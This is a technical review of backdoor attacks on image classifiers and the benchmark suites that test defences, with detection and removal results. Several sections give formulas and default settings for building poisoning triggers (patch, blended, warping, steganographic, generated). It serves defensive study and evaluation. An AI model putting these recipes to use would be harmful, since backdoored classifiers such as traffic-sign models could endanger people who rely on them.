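# Detection and removal rates across trigger types in image backdoor benchmarks

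## Backdoored image classifiers and the suites that test defences

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary images correctly but gives a label chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a particular change, called the trigger. The attacker plants this behaviour during training, and it persists afterwards. The two attacks still used as standard tests, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the first defences followed a year later. There are now too many defences to compare by reading about them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on the subject, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Most of those papers test a new method on a few datasets and a handful of attacks, which vary from paper to paper. Benchmark suites run many attacks against many defences under the same conditions, so they can show whether a defence that stops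 one kind of trigger also stops another.

### How a sticker becomes a backdoor

The German benchmark GTSRB, a standard dataset for traffic sign classifiers, holds 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Suppose an attacker pastes a small yellow square onto the signs in 392 of the training images, one per cent of the total, and changes their labels to "speed limit 80". The network is then trained as usual. Training pushes a network towards whatever in an image predicts its label. The 392 altered images show signs of every kind and have only the square in common, so the network learns to associate the square with a speed limit of 80. It also learns to classify ordinary signs correctly, but a yellow sticker on a stop sign can now make it classify the sign as a speed limit.

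Abad and colleagues write the training set as N pairs of an image x and a label y. The attacker replaces M of the images with φ(x, t), where φ inserts the trigger t, and changes their labels to the target label. The poisoning ratio is M/N. A clean-label attack keeps the original labels, so the altered images still look correctly labelled to a person who checks them.

This is a data-poisoning attack, because the attacker changes only the data. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and can tune the trigger and the network's weights together. Anyone who trains models for others or uploads finished ones can do this. Attackers can use many triggers besides stickers, including faint overlays and slight warps of the whole image.

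Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because no test image has a yellow square on it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that launched the largest of the suites described below, measured a test accuracy of 98.46% on GTSRB for PreAct-ResNet18, a small and popular network, after normal training. A backdoored version could match that figure and still give the attacker's chosen label every time the square appeared. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for four different backdoors planted in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 77.1% and 78.0%, about the same as a clean network's, while the triggers worked on 83% to 99.9% of the images that carried them. A defender who knew the trigger could measure this in minutes, but the defender does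 not know it.

### Four tasks that share two names

Researchers use "detection" and "defence" for at least four different tasks. A method that does one well may be useless for another, because the defender has access to different things in each.

One task is to find the poisoned images in a training set so that they can be removed. The defender has the whole set and may train a temporary model on it to examine how the model processes each image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an enlarged edition of the 2022 work, classifies 32 defences by the inputs each one takes. Four of its detectors for this task (SCAn, SPECTRE, Beatrix and AGPD) need a small batch of trustworthy images as well as the suspect set.

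Some defences try to flag triggered inputs while the model is in use. The defender has a finished model and one incoming image, usually without access to the training data, and must decide whether to trust the model's label before acting on it. According to Wu and colleagues, the detectors STRIP, TeCo and SentiNet need some clean images for reference, while SCALE-UP needs only the model.

Someone who has downloaded a classifier may want to know whether it contains a backdoor before installing it. This requires a yes-or-no answer about the whole model. The defender typically has the weights and a few clean images but has never seen the trigger. This is the least common task in the 2024 BackdoorBench collection, where only two of the 32 methods, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, are labelled "backdoor detection".

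Removal means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. The defender usually has the model and a small clean dataset. For the fine-tuning defences in BackdoorBench, which train the model further, that dataset is 5% of the training data. CLP needs no data because it identifies suspicious parts of the network from the weights alone. Removal doesn't have to follow detection, although Abad and colleagues describe it that way, because a defender can fine-tune any model to try to remove any backdoor it may have. Some defenders instead hold the poisoned data and control the training, and they try to keep the backdoor from forming. Researchers score these defences in the same way as removal because they also produce a model.

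Of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% act after training and 33% act during training. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages.

Detection and removal overlap in practice, which can make scores misleading. Activation clustering looks for poisoned training images, but Wu and colleagues judge it by the model trained after the suspected images are removed. This is a much harsher test than it sounds, because a detector can find most of the poisoned images and still leave the backdoor intact. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning ratio of 10% means 5,000 poisoned ones. A detector that catches 90% of them leaves 500, or roughly 1% of the remaining images, and 1% is among the most common poisoning ratios used in successful attacks. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they retrained models on data that their detectors had cleaned. The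 retrained models improved so little that the researchers saw no value in the comparison.

### Scores for removal

Three percentages describe a model before and after a removal defence. Clean accuracy (C-Acc) is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The other two use test images with the trigger added. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and robust accuracy (R-Acc) is the share it assigns to their true class. A careful evaluator first excludes images whose true class is the target class, as Yu and colleagues do, because a correct answer on those would count as a successful attack.

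An image gets only one label, so ASR and R-Acc cannot add up to more than 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither the correct class nor the attacker's target. If the model now labels a stop sign with a sticker as "no entry", and that was not the target, the attack has failed but the model has still misclassified the sign.

To rank defences it helps to have one number. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate:

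DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1) / 2

The falls in ASR and clean accuracy are both fractions, so DER runs from 0 to 1. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that strengthens the attack without changing clean accuracy also scores 0.5, because the formula ignores a rise in ASR.

A defence that destroys the model can get a higher DER than one that leaves it unchanged. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model starts with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.65%, the normal figure for PreAct-ResNet18 in the 2024 edition. If the defence replaces it with a model that gives every image the same label, other than the attacker's, ASR drops to zero, clean accuracy drops to 10%, and DER is 0.58. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same network starts at only 57.81%, so it has less accuracy to lose and the same replacement scores 0.71. A DER of 0.7 is therefore a poor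 result on CIFAR-10 and may be worthless on Tiny ImageNet.

The 2024 edition also introduces the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR used in DER with the gain in R-Acc. Yu and colleagues tested several removal methods on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch trigger. The table gives their percentages and the DER and RIR calculated from them. Fine-pruning deletes some neurons before further training, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

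| | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.10% | 94.86% | 4.29% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 78.35% | 3.49% | 75.41% | 0.957 | 0.856 |
| Fine-pruning | 70.16% | 2.37% | 24.23% | 0.928 | 0.565 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.91% | 0.06% | 19.02% | 0.833 | 0.433 |

Neural Cleanse has the best ASR, and all three methods score well on DER. But after fine-pruning, the model classifies only a quarter of triggered images correctly. After Neural Cleanse, it loses 28 points of clean accuracy and scores below the no-defence baseline on RIR. These are single runs and no basis for ranking the methods, but they show why readers should look for R-Acc whenever a paper reports a high DER.

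Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of the defences from AI conferences, and 39% of those from security conferences, were reported with clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate DER.

### Scores for detection

A detector labels items as suspicious or clean. The items are images when the defender is checking a training set or a stream of inputs, and whole models when the defender is choosing which one to install. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates.

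AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The defender still has to choose a threshold, and when poisoned items are rare, even a small FPR can mean discarding more clean items than poisoned ones. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% catches 475 poisoned images and discards 2,475 clean ones.

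Plain accuracy is a bad substitute for these rates. If 10% of the images are poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Yu and colleagues score their detectors by accuracy, by recall (another name for TPR) and by F1, which averages recall with the share of flagged items that are poisoned. In their CIFAR-10 test with the BadNets trigger, activation clustering had a recall of 45.11% and an accuracy of 53.96%. At their poisoning ratio of 10%, this implies an FPR of about 45%. The method therefore flagged clean and poisoned images about equally often, so a flag gave no information about whether an image was poisoned. Yu and colleagues nonetheless list it among the methods with promising results.

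### The suites

BackdoorBench is the largest of the suites and has changed a good deal since its first edition in 2022. For that edition, Wu and colleagues ran 8 attacks against 9 defences at 5 poisoning ratios, on 4 datasets and 5 network architectures. Their count of 8,000 evaluations includes 800 attack runs with no defence. They chose classic or recent methods and left out those with too many steps or settings to reproduce reliably.

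The 2024 edition has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences but evaluates only 12 attacks and 16 defences, using 4 architectures and the same datasets and poisoning ratios as the earlier edition. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack-defence pairs, about three-quarters of the 15,360 in a full grid. They also replaced most of the architectures. Only PreAct-ResNet18 appears unchanged in both editions, so its results are the safest to compare between them. Wu, Chen and colleagues published the journal version of *BackdoorBench* in August 2025 with the same number of evaluations and a few more analysis tools.

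The 2024 edition reports C-Acc, ASR, R-Acc and DER but no TPR or FPR, even though the codebase includes many detectors. This is its main limitation for a reader interested in detection, and the online material does not obviously supply the missing rates. The BackdoorBench code repository lists detectors for training sets separately from detectors for inputs at inference time. It also describes a public leaderboard of all attacks against all defences, but the description does not mention detection rates. The start page of the BackdoorBench website still shows the 8 attacks and 9 defences of 2022.

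The older suite TrojanZoo is the closest in design. Wu and colleagues count 8 attacks and 14 defences in it, and its makers looked closely at trigger size and transparency, and at the trade-off between detection accuracy and recovery. BackdoorBox is more of a toolkit of attacks and defences that researchers can call flexibly in their own experiments.

TrojAI is a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and focuses on judging whole models. Yu and colleagues describe it as a closed platform used mainly for competitions in which entrants must tell backdoored models from clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists test and evaluation teams from the US standards institute NIST and three other research institutions. An advantage of a closed test is that entrants cannot tune their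 detectors to models they have never seen.

BackdoorMBTI extends the idea to text and sound, with 11 datasets, 17 attacks and 7 defences. Its published image results cover only one dataset, one architecture and four attacks. Yu and colleagues also repeat each test with noise added to a quarter of the images, and again with a quarter of the labels scrambled, to imitate the dirty data used in real training.

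The last large comparison is a study by Abad and colleagues, not a suite. They tested whether published defences worked outside the settings their inventors had used, running 16 defences with working public code against BadNets, Blended, WaNet (a warping trigger), AdvDoor and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). Their three datasets range from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

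| | BackdoorBench 2022 | BackdoorBench 2024 | BackdoorMBTI, images only | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks run | 8 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Defences run | 9 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Poisoning ratios | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 10% | 10% | 0% to 20% |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | the same four | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Architectures | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, VGG-19, ViT-B/16, DenseNet-121 |

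In the runs with a ratio of 0% in the last column, nobody has attacked the model, so the results show only how much harm the defence does by itself. BackdoorBench has no such setting, although most people who apply a defence will presumably apply it to a clean model.

Abad and colleagues carried out over 3,000 runs. Excluding timeouts and two of the defences, 2,798 runs succeeded, taking more than 170 days of computing. They could not test Narcissus at the full range of poisoning ratios, because a clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target class, and each class in CIFAR-100 is 1% of the data. They also kept each defence's own assumptions about what the defender has, so some defences had more resources than others. They left out CIFAR-10, the dataset on which most defences' reputations rest. Their results overlap with those of the 2024 BackdoorBench on CIFAR-100 for three attacks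 (BadNets, Blended and WaNet) and a handful of defences, which allows only a limited comparison between the two.

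## How patch, blended, warping and sample-specific triggers are made

The function φ(x, t), which inserts a trigger t into an image x, can be almost any image transformation. Five of the attacks in BackdoorBench cover the main possibilities. BadNets overwrites a few pixels, Blended mixes in a faint picture, WaNet warps the image slightly, SSBA hides a string in it, and Input-aware uses a second network to generate a new pattern for each image. Most defences depend on some regularity in the trigger, such as a small size or a constant pattern, and fail when the trigger lacks it.

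### Patch and blended triggers

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of US stop signs. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs. For handwritten digits, the trigger needed only one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images.

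Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the operation as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is the pattern, m is a mask of the same size as the image, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a solid patch, the mask is 1 under the patch and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern replaces the image in one small area and leaves the rest alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), give the suite's default as a pure white square of 3×3 pixels in the lower right corner, with no margin. On a 32×32 image from CIFAR-10 it covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, just under 1%. They use a larger patch on Tiny ImageNet, so the BadNets trigger is not quite the same trigger across the suite's datasets.

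The blended trigger comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. It mixes a pattern into the image at a fixed weight α:

x' = (1 − α)x + αp

Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a random-noise image as blended triggers. BackdoorBench blends the Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image with α = 0.2.

On the usual brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a grey pixel of 100 becomes 255 under the white patch, a change of 155. Pixels outside the patch stay the same. Under the Blended attack, a white part of the cartoon turns the same grey pixel into 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, and a black part turns it into 80. The blended trigger is faint at each pixel, where the change can't exceed 0.2 × 255 = 51, but it changes nearly every pixel. On a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image with a black-and-white cartoon,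 its changes in brightness would add up to 15 to 23 times as much as the patch's.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula that contains both operations, applying the weight α inside a chosen region and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. With α = 1 and a small region, it produces a patch. With a low α and the whole image as the region, it produces a blended trigger. They also tried an intermediate version, a faint pair of sunglasses on photographs of faces. BackdoorBench therefore tests two distant points on a continuum, which differ in both coverage and strength. If a defence stops BadNets but not Blended, a reader can't tell from that result alone whether coverage or strength was responsible.

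### Warping triggers

WaNet adds no pattern at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, move the existing content of the image by tiny distances, on the theory that people are good at spotting foreign objects in a picture and bad at noticing small distortions. The triggered image is

x' = W(x, M)

where M is the warping field and W resamples the image along it. For every pixel of the new image, M gives the place in the old image from which to take the value. This place usually falls between pixels, so W interpolates from the nearest ones.

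The attacker makes M once, in these steps:

1. Lay a grid of k × k control points over the image and draw a random horizontal and vertical displacement for each.
2. Divide the displacements by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a displacement for every pixel.
4. Clip the field so that no sampling point falls outside the image.

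Nguyen and Tran use k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine the whole trigger. They found the distortion almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75.

Suppose the warping field M shifts the sampling point of the grey pixel a quarter of a pixel to the left. If the grey pixel has a brightness of 100 and its left neighbour 180, the new value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120. If the neighbour is also 100, nothing changes. The pixels that M changes therefore depend on the picture. The same field barely changes a clear sky but alters the outline of an aeroplane.

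The attack also changes how the network is trained. At each step the attacker warps about 10% of the images with M and gives them the target label, warps another 20% with M plus random noise but keeps their correct labels, and leaves the rest clean. This teaches the network to respond to M instead of to warping in general. On CIFAR-10 the trained network gave the target label to 99.55% of images warped with M, and correctly classified 93.55% of images with a noisy warp and 94.15% of clean images. According to its *attack.Wanet* documentation, BackdoorBench also fixes the warp first and then modifies images during training.

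### Hidden strings and generated patterns

SSBA uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) train two networks together on clean images. The encoder hides a short string, such as the name of the target class, in an image while leaving the image nearly unchanged. The decoder tries to recover the string. Training penalises both visible differences and decoding errors, so the encoder learns to hide the string where it is least visible. The attacker then passes some training images through the encoder, changes their labels and hands over the dataset. To use the backdoor later, the attacker passes a new image through the same encoder.

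The string is the same for every image, but the pixel changes that carry it vary from image to image. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two different images contain different triggers. They wanted this because the defences of the time relied on finding something that all the triggered images shared.

The classifier may not learn something different for each image. Wu and colleagues found that many other strings of the same length were likely to activate an SSBA backdoor. This suggests that the classifier responds at least partly to traces that the encoder leaves in every image, whichever string it encodes. The trigger would then have a common signature even though its pixels vary from image to image.

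Input-aware uses the mask formula of the patch attack, but a generator network g produces the pattern from the image itself. Nguyen and Tran train g and the classifier at the same time. A generator left to itself would settle on one pattern that works for everything, so they add a diversity loss:

L_div = ‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

Here x and x' are two different clean images, whereas above x' was the triggered version of x. If the generator gives them similar patterns, the denominator is small and the penalty is large. During training, they also put one image's pattern on another image and keep the correct label, so that each pattern should work only on the image it was made for. This mostly worked. Their classifiers correctly labeled 88.16% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.80% of GTSRB images carrying another image's trigger, while assigning almost every image with its own trigger to the target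 class.

BackdoorBench sets Input-aware's mask density to 0.032 by default. If density means the share of the image that the mask covers, the mask takes up about 33 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the area of the white BadNets square.

### Labels that cut across each other

The four families are convenient names, but they don't divide triggers along a single line. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues classify each attack on several scales at once. These are their labels for the five attacks:

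| | Attacker controls | Visibility | Coverage | Mixing | Across images | Static or dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | Visible | Local | Additive | Sample-agnostic | Static |
| Blended | Data | Invisible | Global | Additive | Sample-agnostic | Static |
| WaNet | Data and training | Invisible | Global | Non-additive | Sample-specific | Static |
| SSBA | Data | Invisible | Global | Non-additive | Sample-specific | Dynamic |
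| Input-aware | Data and training | Visible | Local | Additive | Sample-specific | Dynamic |

In their suite, Wu and colleagues classify WaNet as both static and sample-specific. It is static because the attacker applies the same warping field to every image, and sample-specific because the resulting pixel changes depend on each image's content. However, when they compare architectures, they list WaNet among the dynamic attacks.

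Pixel changes are an unreliable test of whether a trigger is sample-specific, because they depend on the original image even when the pattern is fixed. A white patch raises a pixel of 100 by 155 but a pixel of 200 by only 55. Blending in white raises them by 31 and 11. Taken literally, a definition based on the difference between the clean and the triggered image would therefore make BadNets and Blended sample-specific too. Both attacks use the same pattern p on every image, and Li and colleagues define the Blended trigger as p. WaNet has no such pattern. Its trigger is the same on every image if "trigger" means the warping field, but not if it means the field's effect on the pixels.

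The Input-aware trigger is sample-specific, but its pattern is usually easy to see and confined to one part of the image. Readers often associate sample-specific triggers with invisible ones, probably because SSBA is both. A defence that looks for small, conspicuous regions might have some success against Input-aware, but one that relies on finding a single pattern shared by all images should not.

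Some labels vary between sources. Li and colleagues describe the SSBA trigger as additive noise, while the suite lists it as non-additive. Their Blended baseline used a faint square in the corner, so an attack called Blended doesn't always have a global trigger.

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat the type of trigger, the stage at which the attacker acts and whether the trigger depends on the image as separate, often independent questions. This approach is more useful for reading benchmark results, but simpler schemes remain in use. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) divides attacks into static and dynamic ones, with BadNets and Blended as examples of local and global static triggers.

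### When the trigger changes, so does the attacker

Differences in what the attacker controls complicate comparisons between triggers the most. The suite classifies BadNets, Blended and SSBA as data-poisoning attacks, and WaNet and Input-aware as training-controlled attacks. If a defence does well against BadNets and badly against WaNet, the reason may be that a warp is harder to defend against than a patch, or that the WaNet attacker also runs the training.

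The way a network is trained can affect whether a detector catches a warping attack. Nguyen and Tran first trained networks on warped images in the ordinary way. The attack worked, but the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and the detector Neural Cleanse exposed them easily. Neural Cleanse failed only after Nguyen and Tran added images with noisy warps to the training, although the kind of trigger stayed the same. BackdoorBench has no warping attack that changes only the training data, so its results cannot separate the effect of warping from the effect of the modified training.

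The poisoning ratio also understates how many images these attacks alter. At a nominal 10%, BadNets alters 10% of the images. With the settings in their original papers, WaNet alters about 30% and Input-aware about 20%, because both also modify images that keep their correct labels. The suite's 2022 edition also used a different learning-rate schedule for the training-controlled attacks.

SSBA's attacker neither sees nor changes the training procedure, which makes SSBA an exception to the general claim in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) that input-specific patterns require access to the training algorithm and that fixed patterns are therefore more realistic. Input-aware does require that access. Because SSBA has the same kind of attacker as Blended, and both triggers are global and invisible in the suite's terms, the pair gives the fairest available comparison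 between a fixed pattern and a varying one. The comparison is still imperfect because nobody has matched the two for strength.

The original papers distinguish attackers differently. Gu and colleagues let their BadNets attacker change the training procedure, and in some runs they had to adjust the step size and batch size to make training converge. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' paper is much weaker and knows neither the model nor the training data. Abbasi and colleagues discuss WaNet under dataset poisoning and Input-aware under both dataset poisoning and inference-time attacks. Readers can't tell from an attack's name what the attacker could do, so they have to check the experiment.

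### Measurements of the triggers themselves

Wu and colleagues compared triggered and clean images using seven measures of image quality. These included SSIM, which scores how well an image's structure is preserved, and FID, which measures the distance between two collections of images. Four others used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to rate properties such as noisiness and naturalness. Most attacks changed the scores very little. Input-aware was an exception because its training in the suite does nothing to keep the pattern inconspicuous. The low-frequency attack LF, which uses a smooth pattern found by optimisation, stood out on FID.

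These scores are only a rough guide to what people notice. The FID comparison here is between triggered images and clean images of the target class, so a frog labelled "aeroplane" would be far from the aeroplanes even without a trigger. FID is therefore useful mainly for comparing attacks. In Nguyen and Tran's test with human participants, people failed to recognise 38.6% of the warped images as manipulated, but missed only 8.7% of the patched images and 1.4% of the blended ones. The blended trigger, which BackdoorBench calls invisible, was easier to spot than the patch, which it calls visible. The result depends on the blending weight and comes from the inventors of WaNet, but "invisible" in BackdoorBench's table clearly describes the trigger's design and is not a measurement.

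The triggers also differ in their frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and shade and high-frequency waves form edges and fine texture. For the 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues devised the frequency saliency map, which shows how strongly each wave affects the network's score for a class. They calculate the gradient of that score with respect to each frequency, average it over the colour channels and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

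Most of the backdoored networks relied on high frequencies for triggered images. The network attacked with LF relied more on low frequencies, as expected from the attack's design. SSBA and WaNet produced clearly different maps although their images look much alike, so two triggers that a person can't tell apart may give a detector different evidence. But each map comes from one randomly chosen image per setting, and rescaling removes any difference in overall magnitude between the maps. They can suggest ideas about detection, but they aren't enough evidence for a ranking.

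The last measurement is the sharpness of the trained network's loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the network's error on its training data. The low point it reaches can be flat, so that small changes to the weights hardly matter, or sharp, so that the loss rises quickly. Wu and colleagues measured sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction. They used 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and PreAct-ResNet18 networks with a poisoning ratio of 10%, and calculated sharpness separately for clean and triggered images.

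For most fixed patterns, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones, but for SSBA, WaNet and Input-aware it could be very sharp on triggered images. The attacker's control over training can't fully explain this sharpness, because SSBA shows it without that control. BadNets is the exception among the fixed patterns, with a sharp loss on triggered images even though its trigger is the simplest of all. Wu and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation that the patch activates one path through the network very strongly, which would make the output sensitive to small changes along that path.

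Because of the exception, a sharp loss on triggered images doesn't show whether the trigger is a white square or a different hidden pattern in every picture. WaNet was also unusual in that its network was very sharp on clean images too, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.2. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a backdoor can affect how a network learns ordinary images, even when its clean accuracy looks normal.

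## Finding poisoned images in a training set

Most detectors of poisoned training images train a temporary model on the suspect set. For each image, they record the activations of a late layer, several hundred numbers called the image's features. They then group the images by label and analyze one class at a time.

The older methods assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label lie in different parts of feature space. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane". The model labels a real aeroplane "aeroplane" because of its wings and the sky behind it, but it gives a frog image with the trigger the same label because of the trigger. If the features reflect this difference, the aeroplane class contains two groups of images and every other class contains one.

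When poisoned images outnumber clean ones in a class, any rule that treats poisoned images as the minority will pick out the clean ones instead. With a poisoning ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10, the attacker takes about 500 images from each class and labels all 5,000 as aeroplanes. The aeroplane class then has 4,500 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 images per class, so the same ratio gives the target class 10,000 poisoned images and 450 clean ones.

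### Clusters and outlying directions

Activation Clustering tries to separate poisoned images from clean ones within each class. It compresses the images' features (to ten dimensions in BackdoorBench) and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle. The split is arbitrary in a clean class, but in the target class one group should contain the poisoned images, and the method treats the smaller group as poisoned.

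Spectral Signatures looks for a direction instead:

1. Subtract the class's average features from the features of each image.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together.
3. Find the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.

If the trigger shifts the features consistently, the poisoned images should lie far from the average in the direction of that shift. But a large number of poisoned images also distorts the average and covariance of the features. SPECTRE therefore estimates both with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers, and rescales the features before scoring them.

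These methods should work on BadNets and Blended, because the same pattern is likely to shift the features in the same way each time. They should also work on SSBA if the network responds to traces that the encoder leaves in every image. WaNet and Input-aware should be harder, because their attackers also add images with similar changes but correct labels. The network then can't rely on crude traces of the trigger, and the poisoned images may end up closer to the clean ones.

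### Statistics for each class

SCAn and Beatrix use a few trustworthy images to learn what normal features look like. SCAn treats an image's features as the sum of a part common to its class and a part that varies between images, and assumes that this variation is similar in every class. For each class, it tests whether two centres fit the features much better than one. A class where the improvement is unusually large is probably the target. SCAn should catch any trigger that creates a second group of features within a class, but should fail when most classes are poisoned, because no class then stands out.

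Beatrix computes Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of features and so show which features occur together. It flags images whose matrices deviate from those of clean images in the same class. An unusual combination of features could expose a trigger even when each feature looks normal by itself, which should help with sample-specific triggers.

### Activation gradients

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, start from the observation that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean images of the target class similar activations, because both must receive the same label. The images themselves are very different, so the network must have mapped them there from different directions. Their detector, AGPD, estimates these directions from gradients:

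1. For each image x, calculate the gradient of the score for its label with respect to a layer's activations, and average it over all positions in the image. The result, g(x), has one number per channel.
2. Choose a clean image of the same class, x₀, as a reference. Find the image x* whose gradient makes the largest angle with g(x₀).
3. Measure how widely the gradients in each class spread between these two directions. A class with an unusually wide spread is a target class. Use the layer where it stands out most.
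4. Score each image in the target class by its closeness to the reference, remove those that score below 0.05, choose a new x* and repeat.

The closeness score is

s(x) = (1 − cos θ*) / ((1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀))

where θ₀ and θ* are the angles from g(x) to g(x₀) and g(x*). An image at 20° from the reference and 120° from x* scores 0.96 and stays. An image at 110° from the reference and 10° from x* scores 0.01 and goes. Yuan and colleagues run the loop until the class is empty, then go back to the point where the distribution of scores was most stable.

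The shape of the trigger shouldn't matter much to AGPD, provided that the network processes poisoned images differently from clean images with the target label. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups are far apart. The best layer scored 0.485 on activations and 0.696 on gradients for Blended, and 0.497 and 0.623 for SSBA. WaNet, a warping attack, scored 0.544 on activations, slightly more than the 0.529 for BadNets. Poisoned images therefore separate from clean ones under a warping attack, at least in the best layer, and a detector that misses them may be using the wrong layer or the wrong rule.

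### Prediction shifts under dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, usually during training only. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, apply it to the finished temporary model and measure how much confidence the model loses in its original prediction:

PSU(x) = P(x) − average of P′(x) over several runs

The model predicts a class with probability P without dropout and gives that same class probability P′ with dropout. PSU is the difference, P − P′. If dropout lowers the probability of "frog" for a clean frog image from 0.95 to 0.15, the image's PSU is 0.80. If a frog image with a trigger is classified as "aeroplane" and dropout lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.96, its PSU is 0.03, and the method flags it.

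At a suitable dropout rate on CIFAR-10, the BadNets and WaNet models changed their predictions on about 80% of clean images, nearly always to the target class, but changed few predictions on triggered images. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "neuron bias", in which the trigger creates a path to the target class strong enough to survive the loss of many neurons. Clean images also follow this path once their own features are gone. The signal should therefore depend on how strongly the network has learned the trigger, regardless of the trigger's appearance, and should be less reliable for weak backdoors.

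The defender needs some clean, unlabeled images to choose the dropout rate and the threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the clean images' PSU, accepting that they may discard up to about a quarter of the clean training data. They first tried measuring how much the model's confidence varied under dropout, but this failed on WaNet because the confidence sometimes varied as much on triggered images as on clean ones.

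### Rates by trigger

The table gives TPR / FPR in per cent. The PreAct-ResNet18 rows come from Yuan and colleagues, who used BackdoorBench's attack settings. The ResNet-18 rows come from Li and colleagues, who took their SSBA images from BackdoorBench but made the other triggers with backdoor-toolbox. Li and colleagues did not test Input-aware.

| Detector | Dataset, model, poisoning ratio | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
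|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 3.31 |
| Spectral Signatures | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 16.76 / 1.30 | 28.04 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 2.97 | 27.14 / 0.15 | 1.51 / 2.90 |
| Beatrix | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 87.24 / 8.95 | 47.60 / 5.07 | 0.92 / 9.74 | 10.26 / 8.54 | 0.41 / 10.92 |
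| SCAn | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 96.04 / 0.00 | 99.62 / 0.00 | 87.39 / 0.07 | 97.34 / 0.01 | 99.15 / 0.47 |
| AGPD | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 90.06 / 0.03 | 99.98 / 0.02 | 97.80 / 0.31 | 99.62 / 0.04 | 88.25 / 1.13 |
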